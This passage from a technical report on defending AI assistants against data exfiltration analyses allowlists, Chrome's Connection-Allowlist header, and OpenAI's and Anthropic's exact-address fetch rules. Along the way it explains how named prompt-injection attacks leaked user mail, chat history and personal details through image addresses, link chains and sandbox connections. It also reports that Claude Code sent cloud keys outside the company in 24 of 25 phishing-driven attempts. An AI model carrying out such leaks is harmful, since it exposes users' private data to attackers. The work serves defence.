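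A list also makes repairs easier. If a permitted host turns out to be unsafe, the developer can remove it and stop every attack that depends on it, whatever the injected text looks like. A vendor that runs the service can make the change for all customers at once.

Anthropic's experience with its coding agent, Claude Code, also supports limiting agents' network access. In a security exercise that InfoQ describes, a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to find cloud access keys and send them outside the company. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model could hardly have detected the attack, because the instruction came from its user. Permission prompts are also a weak defence, since users approved about 93% of them. Anthropic has therefore put most of its engineering effort for these agents into containment, though it says many of the most surprising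 failures have also occurred in containment.

Microsoft, too, combines the list with other defences. In its July 2025 account of them, Microsoft writes that after Rehberger's report on images it looked for similar leaks and also blocked certain untrusted links. Customers can label sensitive files so that Copilot doesn't summarise them, which leaves less for an attacker to steal. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft also ran a public contest in which more than 800 people attacked defences against prompt injection, and released a dataset of over 370,000 of their prompts.

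These layers make attacks harder, but the number of layers is a poor measure of how well they work together. EchoLeak passed the classifier, the link filter and the Content Security Policy because each had a separate gap, and the researchers could look for those gaps one at a time. SearchLeak also suggests that Microsoft's search for similar flaws was incomplete. A year after Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, Copilot permitted a host that fetched addresses for strangers. Microsoft may have overlooked Bing's image search, or it may have added the wildcard or the feature after the repair.

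### How to review a list

The cases other than Superhuman's show why a host isn't necessarily safe just because the developer owns it, though developers sometimes assume it is. Reddy and Gujral, for example, recommend permitting only the company's own hosts that the product needs, which would have excluded the Google host in Superhuman's case.

| Flaw | Owner of the permitted host | Question that would have revealed the problem |
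|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft | Does the host fetch addresses that outsiders supply? |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft | Does the host fetch addresses that outsiders supply? |
| ForcedLeak | Nobody, until the researchers bought it | Is the domain's registration current? |
| Superhuman | Google | Can an outsider read what the host stores? |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic | Can an outsider read what the host stores? |

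Checking ownership is the easiest part to automate. A program can look up each domain's registration every day and warn the developer well before the registration expires. The developer should also keep renewing any domain it has ever listed, because older versions of its software may still permit that domain and renewal costs very little compared with a leak of customer records.

Finding out what a host does takes more work. According to InfoQ, Cowork shows that permitting a domain grants access to every function reachable through it. A large host such as `www.bing.com` may have hundreds of functions, run by teams that don't know about the assistant. The reviewer therefore has to check whether any of these functions fetches an address on request, or accepts data without a login or from somebody else's account.

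Serving an assistant's images from a host that does nothing else is much simpler. If the host only returns stored files and keeps its logs private, an attacker gains little by having the assistant request an address there. The developers would have to copy their icons and generated pictures to the new host, but they would then have one small service to check. They would still need a proxy for images from the wider web, and would have to limit which addresses it fetches. Signatures on those addresses wouldn't help if anyone could get an address signed, as with GitHub's proxy in CamoLeak.

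A company that can't move its files to a separate host can permit only the folder that holds them. In Superhuman's case, permitting only the pictures folder would probably have excluded the forms. This protects less than a separate host, because browsers don't check the folder after a redirect, but it is better than permitting the whole host.

A review also goes out of date, so the developer should record why each host is on the list, who is responsible for it and when somebody last checked it, and remove hosts it no longer needs. Reviews on a fixed schedule would catch most expired domains, but they would be too slow to catch a function that another team adds to a permitted host the day after a review. That team therefore needs to know that an assistant with access to private data can reach its service.

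## Chrome's Connection Allowlists

A Content Security Policy can't stop data from leaving through an ordinary link, even if the developer chooses the permitted hosts carefully. In 2025 Google engineers proposed a new header, `Connection-Allowlist`, which applies a single list of permitted addresses to every connection a page opens. Websites could try it in Chrome 148 to 151, and Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 152* (2026) announced its general release on 25 August 2026.

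### Reasons for a separate header

Mike West of Google, who also edits the CSP standard, wrote the draft specification. He gives three reasons in *Connection Allowlists* for not adding to CSP instead.

- CSP sorts requests by type, which is irrelevant to a leak. Private data in a request for a font does as much harm as private data in a request for an image, yet developers have to make a separate decision about each.
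- CSP's way of listing hosts is clumsy and produces very long headers.
- CSP's coverage is incomplete. It handles ordinary web requests well, but engineers have struggled to fit DNS prefetching, WebRTC and other kinds of connection into it.

The new header's narrow purpose also avoids the old dispute over whether CSP should prevent exfiltration. If the header comes with an "explicit promise to developers", designers of future browser features that open connections will know that their features have to obey the list.

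*Connection Allowlists*, an explainer from WICG, the W3C community group where engineers work out early proposals, limits the proposal to connections that the browser deliberately opens for a page. The proposal excludes the covert channels that Artur Janc had considered impossible to close, and it doesn't try to keep malicious scripts off the page.

### How the browser checks an address

Suppose the chat product at `https://chat.example.com` sends this header with its page:

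```
Connection-Allowlist: (response-origin
    "https://images.example.net/icons/*"
    "https://api.example.com/*"); report-to=leaks
```

The token `response-origin` stands for the site that sent the page. The other entries are patterns in which an asterisk matches any text. The browser compares an address with each entry before opening a connection and refuses to connect if none matches.

Allowlist patterns can be too broad. An example in West's draft permits subdomains of `example` under any ending, such as `.com` or `.org`. This is convenient for a company with a website in every country, but a stranger may own the same name under an ending the company never registered. Listing each domain is safer for a page with private data. West also advises permitting only encrypted connections, because an attacker who tampers with DNS could otherwise direct a permitted name to another server.

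A DNS prefetch only looks up a host name, so the browser compares that name with the host part of each pattern and ignores the rest, including the path. In the example, the browser may look up `images.example.net` even though the page can load files from only one folder on that host.

A mistake in the header can make the policy stricter or disable it. Under the draft, the browser skips any entry it can't read, which leaves a shorter allowlist. But if the developer forgets the parentheses around the list, the browser finds no valid list and applies no restriction. Chrome's developer tools show such errors, so developers should check there before relying on a new policy.

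The last part of the header names a place to send reports of blocked connections. With a second header, `Connection-Allowlist-Report-Only`, the browser sends reports without blocking anything. A sample report from Helme includes the page's address, the blocked address and the allowlist, so these reports can contain private data, as CSP's can.

Report URI, a company that collects these reports for websites, stores only one in ten by default, according to its guide to the header. That is enough to find a missing allowlist entry that affects thousands of visitors, but a single attempt to steal one user's mail would probably go unrecorded, so a chat provider should store every report.

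### One policy and five requests

The table shows how this list and the CSP from the earlier example handle five requests. The CSP permits images from `images.example.net`, script connections to `api.example.com`, and anything from the page's own site.

| Request from the chat page | Connection Allowlist | CSP |
|---|---|---|
| Image at `https://images.example.net/icons/pot.png?page=soup` | Allowed | Allowed |
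| Image at `https://images.example.net/uploads/pan.png` | Blocked, because the folder is not on the list | Allowed |
| Text that a script sends to `https://images.example.net/icons/notes` | Allowed | Blocked, because the host is listed only for images |
| Link to `https://photos.example.org/` that the user clicks | Blocked | Allowed |
| Script request to `https://api.example.com/old`, which redirects to `https://api.example.com/new` | First request allowed, redirect refused | Both allowed |

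Neither policy stops the word "soup" from reaching the image host. Like CSP, the new header doesn't protect data that a permitted host forwards or stores where outsiders can read it, as happened in EchoLeak and Superhuman. It does enforce limits on folders more reliably, because CSP ignores the path after a redirect, while Chrome blocks redirects by default under the new header.

A website should send both the Connection Allowlist and CSP headers. Connection Allowlists ignore request types, so a script can send text to a host that the developer listed for icons. If the page has both policies, a connection has to pass both, and CSP blocks the script's connection in this example.

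Blocking links closes CSP's largest gap, but it would make many chat products much less useful, because users expect to open the sources an assistant cites. WICG foresaw similar trouble with sign-in and payment pages, which may send the user through several sites that the developer can't predict, and suggested a separate setting for navigation. However, in Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, the header's data structure has settings for redirects and WebRTC but none for links.

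### What Chrome 152 enforces

The early draft of the feature blocked every redirect, and in its section on WebRTC, West wrote of having "no idea how any of this works". Chrome's version has since added two parameters, `redirects` and `webrtc`. Chrome blocks both kinds of connection by default, and a developer can permit either by setting its parameter to `allow`.

WebRTC needs its own switch because a video call may connect directly to another person's computer, whose address the developer can't list in advance. In Mozilla's *[wpt-sync] Sync PR 59539*, a copy of a change to Chromium's tests, the engineer Andrew Verge explains that Chrome enforces the block in two places. The process that runs the page doesn't create the connection, and the main browser process doesn't provide the network access the connection would need. The second block still works if an attacker has taken control of the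 page's process.

According to the tests, a redirect should fail by default even when it leads back to the same permitted site. This is stricter than Report URI's guide suggests, which describes Chrome as refusing redirects to addresses that are not on the list. A developer who turns on the header without testing it may therefore break ordinary pages that have moved.

Report URI warns that the `redirects=allow` setting lets any permitted site redirect the browser to one that is not on the list. This makes the setting weaker than CSP for images and other resources, because CSP checks the host after every redirect. A developer who needs redirects can allow them and use a strict CSP to check where images and connections made by scripts end up, but CSP won't check links.

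Coverage grew during the trial. *Intent to Experiment* (Chromestatus, 2026) reported in March that the trial would first cover page resources, navigation, redirects and several kinds of prefetching. WebRTC, WebSocket (which keeps a connection open for messages in both directions) and some other connections would follow.

According to Google's release notes, Chrome 152 applies the allowlists to both pages and workers (scripts that run in the background), but the notes don't list every connection type. The shared browser tests include WebSocket connections, and the tests on Searchfox, Mozilla's code search site, also cover forms, embedded objects and style sheets. These tests define what a browser should do, so they don't prove that the August release closed every route.

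The allowlist may not fully cover payments. Setting up a web payment can make the browser download files that install a background script. According to Mozilla's *show bug* page, when Chromium's engineers wrote tests for the downloads, Chrome did not yet enforce the list when installing the script, though another change was about to add this. A page that displays a model's answers can avoid this possible gap by turning off payments.

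The list can also block services that a site needs. Some websites use Chrome's built-in system to let users sign in with an outside account. Two days after the release, Chrome for Developers' *FedCM* (2026) warned that these sites must add the account provider's addresses to their list, or users may be unable to log in.

### Limits that the draft admits

The most serious limit is that a list applies to one page, not the whole site. A malicious script on a restricted page may be able to reach another page of the same site that has a looser list, for example by opening it in a new window, and make its request from there.

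West's remedy is to sandbox the restricted page, so that the browser treats it as belonging to no site. The script then can't control the site's other pages, but it can still send messages to pages that accept them. The header doesn't cover messages between windows, which stay inside the browser. If the receiving page puts a message's contents into a web request, that page's own allowlist determines whether the browser sends the request.

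A service worker is a script that a website installs in the browser to handle requests for its pages, often so that they work offline. It has its own allowlist, which may permit hosts that the page's list does not. In the tests on Searchfox, the page's list determines whether the browser may load the worker's script, and the worker's list then governs the worker's requests. If the worker tries to send a page to a new address, both lists must permit the address, according to Searchfox's copy of the navigation tests. A developer who restricts a page therefore needs to restrict its service worker too, or not install one.

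### The W3C review and other browsers

In November 2025, West (2025) asked W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web features, to look at the proposal. Toreini (2026) replied for the group in February that the goal was good and the proposal "generally sensible", but raised several concerns, including the lack of a position from other browser makers and whether average developers wanted the feature.

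Toreini also asked whether a malicious reporting address could collect private data from the blocked requests. West (2026) replied that an attacker would first have to control the server's response headers, and with that control could change the policy anyway. This answer holds for prompt injection, because a sentence in an email can't change the chat product's headers.

In June, West told the group that feedback from the trial was "relatively positive" and mostly consisted of requests for more features. This is the proposer's own summary, and it covers how well the header suits developers, not how well it withstands attacks. Toreini then asked whether differences between CSP's reports and the allowlist's could leak information. West replied that the browser checks CSP first and checks the allowlist only if CSP permits the request, so a blocked request produces a report from only one of them.

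Mozilla and Apple had not taken formal positions by February 2026, and Chromestatus still listed "No signal" for both in March. Mozilla routinely imports tests that all browser makers share, so its copies of the tests don't indicate support. Microsoft has been more active. Its *Connection Allowlists* describes a trial in the Edge browser that ran until 8 September.

According to Report URI's guide, browsers not based on Chromium ignore the header, so it doesn't protect people who use a chat product in Firefox or Safari. The provider can't choose its users' browsers, so it still needs a strict CSP alongside the new header.

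### Programs that a model writes

Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026) names AI-generated code as a main use and gives the example of Sheets Canvas, where users run generated code. West told the architecture group that the people now asking for such a header mostly want to confine untrusted content from agents, and that Google and Microsoft were interested in this use.

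The header suits these programs better than it suits a whole chat page. A program that draws a chart or calculates a mortgage needs no network connection once it has its data. The provider can load it in a sandboxed frame with an empty list, `Connection-Allowlist: ()`, which permits no connections. A strict CSP would already block images and ordinary script requests, but the empty list also blocks links, DNS prefetching and WebRTC.

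The sandbox is essential here because it keeps the program from using the chat page's looser list. The chat page must also limit which of the program's requests it carries out. If it displays any image or opens any address the program requests, the empty list does little to prevent leaks.

The provider should also serve the program separately, so that the program can have its own header. If the chat page instead writes the program's text directly into the frame, no server sends a header for it, and the frame inherits the chat page's list, which probably permits several hosts that the program doesn't need.

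### Interfaces supplied by tools

Some tools now supply a small interface, such as a map or a booking form, as well as text, and the chat product displays the interface in a frame. MCP Apps (an extension of the Model Context Protocol) and OpenAI's Apps SDK (a kit for building apps inside ChatGPT) both support this. In each, the tool's developer lists the domains that the interface needs, and the chat product sets the frame's Content Security Policy from that list.

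An allowlist works well when the tool's developer is honest. If a hotel's booking form displays a review that contains malicious code, the browser stops that code from sending data to any domain the hotel didn't declare. But a dishonest developer can declare a domain of its own. The chat company can still review the declared domains before it accepts the tool, and an administrator can refuse a tool that declares too many. Neither can tell from the declaration what the developer will do with the data it receives.

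This kind of policy also has CSP's usual gaps, such as links. A chat product could close more of them if it could impose a connection allowlist on the frame, but currently the list normally comes from whoever serves the frame's content. Maslen's *Intent to Prototype* warns that a page with a strict list can pass data to a frame with a looser one, which then sends it out.

Maslen, an engineer at Microsoft, is working on a solution in which the outer page sets the allowlist for a frame. The frame's content must opt in, either by having a list at least as strict or by sending a header that accepts the outer page's list. Content that the page writes directly into the frame is opted in automatically. The browser doesn't load content that hasn't opted in. Frames and workers inside the frame inherit the restriction, and the browser repeats the check whenever the frame moves to a new address.

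For a chat product, this would make a tool's declaration a much more complete limit. The tool's developer would have to cooperate, but the chat company could require that before displaying the interface. Chromium's code compares the two lists entry by entry as text, so a developer who asks for one folder might fail the check even if the chat product permits the whole host. Chat companies could avoid this by giving developers the exact header to send. Maslen's announcement gives no release date.

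### Requests that start outside the browser

Even a perfect allowlist in the browser covers only part of what a tool can do. When the model calls a tool, the details it supplies go to the tool's server, whether or not the tool displays an interface. A booking tool has to receive the user's dates, for example, but a prompt injection might make the model add something from the user's mailbox. The chat company therefore also has to limit what the model may send in the call.

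Fetch tools and code sandboxes on the provider's servers need their own allowlist, because no browser applies the header there. The provider can make a proxy their only route to the network and have it refuse any address not on the list. The proxy should check the whole address before connecting and look up host names itself, so that a program can't leak data through a DNS query.

Instead of copying Chrome's ban on redirects, the proxy can check each new address against the list, as CSP does, so that pages that have moved can still load. West hesitated to do this in the browser partly because of the privacy leak that CSP's designers had faced, but a fetch tool that isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts doesn't have that problem.

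## ChatGPT and Claude: fetching only addresses that are already known

A typical list of permitted hosts still lets an agent request any address on those hosts, including one it has just composed from its user's mail. OpenAI and Anthropic apply a stricter exact-address rule in ChatGPT and Claude, which lets the agent fetch an address only if the complete address, including the query, is already known from a permitted source. Software outside the model enforces the rule, so it still applies after a prompt injection has succeeded.

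Before an agent fetches an address, OpenAI looks it up in an index of the public web, while Anthropic checks whether it has already appeared in the conversation. Both rules are meant to stop the agent from writing private text into an address, but a host can still learn something from which of its addresses the agent requests.

### OpenAI's first fix trusted whole domains

Johann Rehberger told OpenAI in early 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data through markdown images. OpenAI had no bug bounty programme yet. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger recalls that the company's emails showed little interest in fixing the problem.

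In December 2023 OpenAI added a check called `url_safe` to decide whether ChatGPT could load an address. OpenAI didn't explain how the check worked. Rehberger guessed that ChatGPT might look images up in the index of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Rehberger found ways past the check by experimenting, and presented some of them at a security conference in 2024. ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps lacked the check in places, so fixing the website did not protect everyone.

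One gap resembled the faults in other companies' lists of permitted hosts. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* explains that the check accepted whole domains, including `windows.net`. Customers of Microsoft's cloud service can store files under that domain and read the logs of requests for them, so anyone with an account could collect the data in any requests ChatGPT made for their files. Rehberger found a second domain with readable logs, `apache.org`.

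In the demonstration, a malicious document made ChatGPT leak the user's recent conversations. By then, OpenAI had given the model access to material from earlier chats, so one document could expose much more than the chat where the user opened it. Rehberger had reported the gaps in October 2024, and some could still be exploited when the demonstration appeared. He wanted OpenAI to publish the list of trusted domains and let business customers change it. A public list would have let outside researchers look for unsafe entries, but attackers could have done the same.

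OpenAI tightened the check around August 2025. It introduced an allowlist for the addresses ChatGPT opens in response to ShadowLeak, an attack by researchers at the security firm Radware. A later Radware attack, ZombieAgent, bypassed the allowlist because OpenAI had not restricted very small additions to an address, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a news report from January 2026. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from opening links in emails unless the links met certain conditions, such as appearing in a well-known public index.

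### How ChatGPT checks an address

OpenAI explained its current rule on 28 January 2026 in a blog post and a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. If an address already exists on the public web independently of any user's conversation, OpenAI reasons, it is much less likely to contain that user's private data. The rule has four steps:

1. A crawler, a program that explores public web pages as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
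2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, software looks for exactly the same address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the agent can load it, whether it leads to an article or an image.
4. If the address is not there, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning and waits for permission.

If the crawler has visited the recipe page, the soup picture's address, `https://images.example.net/pot.png?page=soup`, is in the index and ChatGPT can display the picture. If a prompt injection makes the model replace `soup` with a sentence from the user's mailbox, the resulting address is almost certainly not in the index. The check does not require detecting that the sentence is private or identifying the host's owner.

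Embrace The Red adds that once a user types an address into a message, ChatGPT also seems to accept that address for the rest of the chat. This exception is sensible because people often want help with a page that no crawler has found.

OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a program that checks only the first domain may send a request to an attacker. A strict list would also block much of the web and cause frequent warnings, which might teach people to click through them without thinking.

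The first reason applies only to a badly enforced list, since a program can check every new address after a redirect. OpenAI's experience with `windows.net` is a better reason. That host didn't redirect anything, but outsiders could read the requests it received. An exact-address rule would have blocked the leak because the private text in the address made it unfamiliar, even though the domain was well known.

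The rule would also have stopped the image leaks in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and Superhuman, where the agent composed a new address on a permitted host. It would not have prevented the theft of files from Claude Cowork, which restricted the hosts it could contact but allowed uploads to Anthropic. The stolen files were in the body of the request, and the address was ordinary.

OpenAI promises only that the agent won't "quietly" leak user-specific data through the addresses it fetches. The promise doesn't cover leaks that the user approves or data sent through a form or file upload. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that a page is truthful or free of malicious instructions, so a prompt injection could still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer even if no data leaks.

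OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls the mechanism Safe Url and explains why it doesn't depend on detecting attacks. One prompt injection that outside researchers reported in 2025 looked much like an ordinary work email, and it succeeded half the time in tests where the user made a particular request. According to OpenAI, filters for incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks of this kind, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

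OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it caps refunds in software to limit the damage. Safe Url similarly limits what a deceived model can do. OpenAI reports that the model refuses in most of the attacks it knows about, so Safe Url only has to handle the rest. That is encouraging, but the count can't include attacks that went unnoticed.

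### Which addresses Claude may fetch

Anthropic introduced its web fetch tool in September 2025. Claude chooses an address, and Anthropic's servers retrieve the page if the address has already appeared in a permitted part of the conversation. Willison (2025) had wondered whether a fetch tool could accept only addresses from the user's own prompts, but found that Claude could also fetch addresses from the results of the developer's own tools and from earlier searches and fetches. Claude could not fetch an address it had made up, or one that came from code running in Anthropic's sandbox.

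Even an address in a user message may come from a stranger. In many applications, the developer's software writes the user message that Claude receives, and may paste an incoming email into it. Every link in that email then counts as an address from the user.

Anthropic did not present the rule as complete protection. *Web fetch tool*, its documentation from June 2026, told developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Developers concerned about leaks could turn the tool off, limit the number of fetches or list the permitted domains. This advice was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own chat app, which could both remember personal details from past conversations and open pages written by strangers.

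In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul showed that this combination was unsafe. Willison (2026) explains that Claude could follow links in any page it had already fetched, and the owner of a website can create as many links as they like. Paul's website got Claude to visit a series of its pages, and Claude's choice of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Claude composed none of the addresses itself, so the software enforced the rule correctly, but the rule allowed addresses supplied by an attacker.

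Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it paid Paul no bounty. It fixed the chat app by no longer letting Claude follow links it finds in fetched pages, so an outsider can no longer give Claude new addresses by getting it to open a single page.

In the personal blog post *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb dates Paul's disclosure to 9 July and argues that a tool that only reads pages still sends information out, even with this channel closed. The argument is correct, but the fix makes theft considerably harder because an attacker has far fewer addresses to use.

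The fix does not apply by default to applications that other developers build on Claude. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese version of the documentation from November 2026, the web fetch tool still permits links from earlier fetches by default. Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running developers' agents, received an exact-address rule only on 7 October 2026. The service also permits links from pages the agent has fetched, according to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

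| Where the address appeared | Claude chat app since July 2026 | Claude API by default | Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Web search result | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Page that Claude fetched earlier | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Output of another tool | Refused | Allowed if the developer runs the tool | Refused |
| Only in Claude's own text | Refused | Refused | Refused |

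Developers who use the API can change these defaults with the `url_sources` setting. They can permit addresses from searches but refuse those from fetched pages, which is roughly the chat app's rule. Anyone who connects Claude to email or other private data should do this, unless the agent needs to follow links.

The setting also helps when a tool that the developer runs repeats text that Claude wrote, for example in an error message or a program's output. If that text contains an address, the default rule treats the address as coming from the tool, although Claude composed it. Developers can exclude particular tools or permit only the tools they name. Naming the permitted tools is safer, because new tools won't automatically become sources of addresses.

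Anthropic's tool also refuses to fetch an address that seems to contain a password or an access key, unless the credential appeared in the text of a user message or in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. This check could stop some of the most damaging leaks even when the address comes from a permitted source. However, it doesn't protect the ordinary text of an email, and it works only if the software recognises the credential.

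Anthropic also lets companies combine the rule with lists of permitted hosts. Since 20 October 2026, administrators have been able to turn web fetch off or limit it to certain domains for a whole organisation. In Managed Agents, an address must satisfy both the organisation's list and the agent's own list, even if Claude reaches it through a redirect. The exact-address rule prevents Claude from composing an address on a permitted host, and the lists block unlisted hosts.

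### What the choice of address can reveal

Suppose an agent can choose among *N* permitted addresses on one host, and the host's owner has assigned a meaning to each in advance. The owner can then learn at most log₂ *N* bits from seeing which address the agent requests. With 1,000 addresses, the limit is about 10 bits per fetch.

This is very little compared with the several sentences that might fit in an address the agent can compose freely. But 10 bits are enough to reveal someone's birthday without the year, and a single bit can reveal whether a company plans to accept an offer. Any fetch tool that lets the model choose what to read from a stranger's host has this weakness to some extent.

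Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the problem. The crawler's index doesn't solve it, because an attacker can publish pages and wait for the crawler to find them. GitHub's signed image addresses had the same weakness, and the researcher behind CamoLeak exploited it.

A cache can reduce the leak by keeping a copy of each page the agent has fetched. If the agent requests the same page again, the cache supplies the copy and the host receives no second request. If an agent makes ten fetches, each to one of four addresses, its choices can convey up to 20 bits without a cache. A cache reduces this to about six bits, including any information in the order of the requests, because the host receives at most one request for each address.

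Rehberger suggests keeping copies of pages for at least a few minutes, or refusing to visit the same full address twice in one session, but had not tested whether ChatGPT already did either. Refusing repeat visits may be inconvenient for pages that change often, such as live scores, but for most reading an agent can use the copy.

These measures help less when a host has thousands of permitted addresses, because the agent rarely needs to request any of them twice. Limiting the number of fetches is then more useful. Five fetches from 1,000 addresses can convey at most about 50 bits, however the agent chooses them. Anthropic's `max_uses` setting limits how many fetches Claude can make in response to one user message, but it has no default value. A limit per host for the whole conversation would be better suited to preventing leaks, since an agent could still consult many websites.

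Anthropic caches fetched pages, but its June documentation describes this as a way to improve performance and notes that the behaviour may change. Developers can also bypass the cache to get fresh content. They should therefore treat it as an extra obstacle to attackers, not as their main protection.

A cache would also have done little against Paul's website if the site had kept producing links that Claude had never visited. Anthropic stopped permitting links found in fetched pages, which left only addresses from users and search results. Caching and limits on repeated visits work better when an attacker can't easily add new addresses during the conversation.

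OpenAI's strictest use of caching is Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT in this mode can browse only stored copies of pages, so no live requests leave OpenAI's network. An attacker therefore learns nothing from the agent's choice of pages, because the attacker's server never receives a request.

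Users give up a lot for this protection. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be out of date or missing. The setting also turns off agent mode and Deep Research, which prepares long reports from many web pages. ChatGPT can't download files for data analysis, although users can still upload their own. OpenAI doesn't recommend the setting for most users, which seems right, but it is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to discuss confidential documents and only occasionally needs the web.

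Even then, OpenAI doesn't guarantee that no data can leave. Data may still leave through connected apps, and Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable all of them in company workspaces. Administrators have to decide which apps and actions to permit, and OpenAI advises them to avoid any action whose results an attacker might be able to see. Lockdown Mode also doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

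### Warning dialogs

When an address is not in the index, ChatGPT may ask the user what to do. In OpenAI's example from January 2026, a dialog titled "Check this link is safe" tells the user that the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation with another site. The dialog shows the address and lets the user copy or open it.

Most people can't tell from a long web address whether it contains private data. In March, OpenAI described a more helpful approach, in which ChatGPT shows the user the information it would send. People can decide much more easily whether they want a website to have their home address than whether they trust an unfamiliar link. But the software has to identify the information correctly, and it may miss something that the model has reworded.

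OpenAI offers no measurements to support its worry that frequent warnings train people to click without thinking. The closest figure comes from Claude Code, where users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concerned actions that the users wanted, so the figure doesn't show how often people approved something harmful. People may also treat a warning about a link differently from a prompt in a coding tool. Still, someone who approves nearly every request could easily approve a dangerous one out of habit.

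The index should make warnings less common. If ChatGPT can open ordinary public pages without asking, users will see a warning mainly when something is unusual. They may then pay more attention to it, though only a study of real users could show how much more.

A prompt injection could also make the model encourage the user to open the link. The application should therefore write the warning itself and leave out the model's explanation of why the link is necessary. OpenAI's promise doesn't cover this kind of persuasion, since it applies only to leaks that happen without the user noticing.

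When another page would do, ChatGPT doesn't need to ask the user. It can have the agent look for a different source, so the user doesn't have to judge anything and the task can often continue. This is also the only safe response when a task runs overnight with nobody there to answer.

Anthropic's tool returns an error to Claude instead of showing such a dialog, and Claude continues without the page. Users who want Claude to read the page can put the address in a message. Copying an address takes more effort than pressing a button, so users have more time to reconsider. But someone who trusts Claude might copy an address it has just written, and the rule would then permit the fetch.

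### Requests that bypass the rules

An exact-address rule works only if the software checks every request against it. OpenAI uses Safe Url for page visits and bookmarks in its browser, Atlas, and for searches and page visits in Deep Research. ChatGPT can also create and run small programs in its Canvas editor and in ChatGPT Apps. OpenAI runs these programs in a sandbox that detects unexpected connections and prompts the user for consent.

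Rehberger still worried mainly that some developers at OpenAI might not know about the rule and build features without it. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API logs unpatched data exfiltration* describes an example. OpenAI gives developers a page of logs where they can read the answers their applications have received from its models. When a developer opened a log, the page loaded the markdown images in it from outside servers.

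In PromptArmor's scenario, a financial company's application blocked a malicious answer before its users saw it. A developer who later opened the answer in OpenAI's log viewer could still leak a customer's passport and financial details. People who review suspicious answers are especially likely to trigger such a leak. A log viewer has little need to display outside images, so OpenAI could prevent the leak by showing the answer as plain text.

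Data can also leak through code sandboxes. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's supposedly isolated sandbox could communicate with the public internet, and that a single malicious prompt could use this connection to leak messages and uploaded files. The rule for fetching pages did not prevent this because the data left by a separate path.

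Anthropic's documented rule is narrower than OpenAI's because it applies only to the web fetch tool. Developers who display Claude's answers on their own web pages still have to restrict images, for example with a Content Security Policy. The fetch tool mainly retrieves text and PDFs and, according to the June documentation, can't handle pages that need JavaScript to display their content. Opening a page with the tool should therefore cause far fewer additional requests than opening it in a full browser.

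### Convenience and trust

OpenAI's rule is convenient for research on the public web, because an agent can follow links without asking as long as the crawler has already found them. The rule works less well for a news story that is a few minutes old, or for a document that only people with the link can open. It may also block a search on a shop's website, because the agent would have to compose an address containing the user's search words.

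Claude can read a new or unlisted page if the user supplies its address, but in the chat app it can't follow the links on that page. To read a manual spread over fifty web pages, it has to find each page through a search or get the address from the user. This inconvenience may be why Anthropic still lets developers have Claude follow such links by default, since many of them build research tools that handle no private data.

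OpenAI's rule depends on keeping the crawler separate from users, so the company has to keep records of its agents' browsing out of the index. Anyone can add an address to the index by publishing it, but only without knowing what a future conversation will contain. If OpenAI added addresses that its agents had tried to fetch, an address containing private data could enter the index and seem safe the next time.

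The protection Anthropic's rule gives depends on who can put an address into the conversation. In the chat app, only the user and the search engine can do this. Under the API's default settings, the owners of pages Claude reads and the makers of tools the developer runs can too. A developer who adds a tool may not realise that this also changes which addresses Claude can fetch.

Anthropic could restore much of the lost convenience by combining the two approaches. Claude could follow a link from a fetched page if an independent crawler had already recorded exactly that address. It could then read an established manual one page at a time, but would refuse links that a server had just created for one visitor. An attacker could still publish many pages in advance, so Anthropic would also need to limit how many pages Claude can fetch from one host.

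## Browser agents: limits on which sites they may read and write to

The address rules for ChatGPT and Claude limit what an agent can load, but a browser agent can also fill in forms, write messages and press buttons, often on sites where its user is logged in. It can therefore give private data to a stranger without composing an address. In response, browser makers have started to restrict which sites an agent may read and which it may act on. They are adapting the same-origin policy, which stops scripts on one website from reading another website's pages.

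### The same-origin policy

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin as the scheme, host and port in a page's address. A script may read another page only if all three match. The table shows what a script on the recipe page at `https://example.com/recipes/soup` can read.

| Page | Can the script read it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `https://example.com/recipes/bread` | Yes | Only the path differs |
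| `http://example.com/recipes/bread` | No | Different scheme |
| `https://mail.example.com/inbox` | No | Different host |
| `https://example.com:8080/recipes/bread` | No | Different port |

The same-origin policy restricts reading much more than sending. A page can load a picture from any host, which is why tracking pixels work. People can also copy text from an email into a form on another site, because browsers treat the copying as intentional.

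An agent can do the same copying without any decision by the user. It reads the mailbox for one task, and the text stays in its history. A page it opens later may contain a prompt injection instructing the agent to disclose that text. No script reads across origins, so the browser has nothing to block. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

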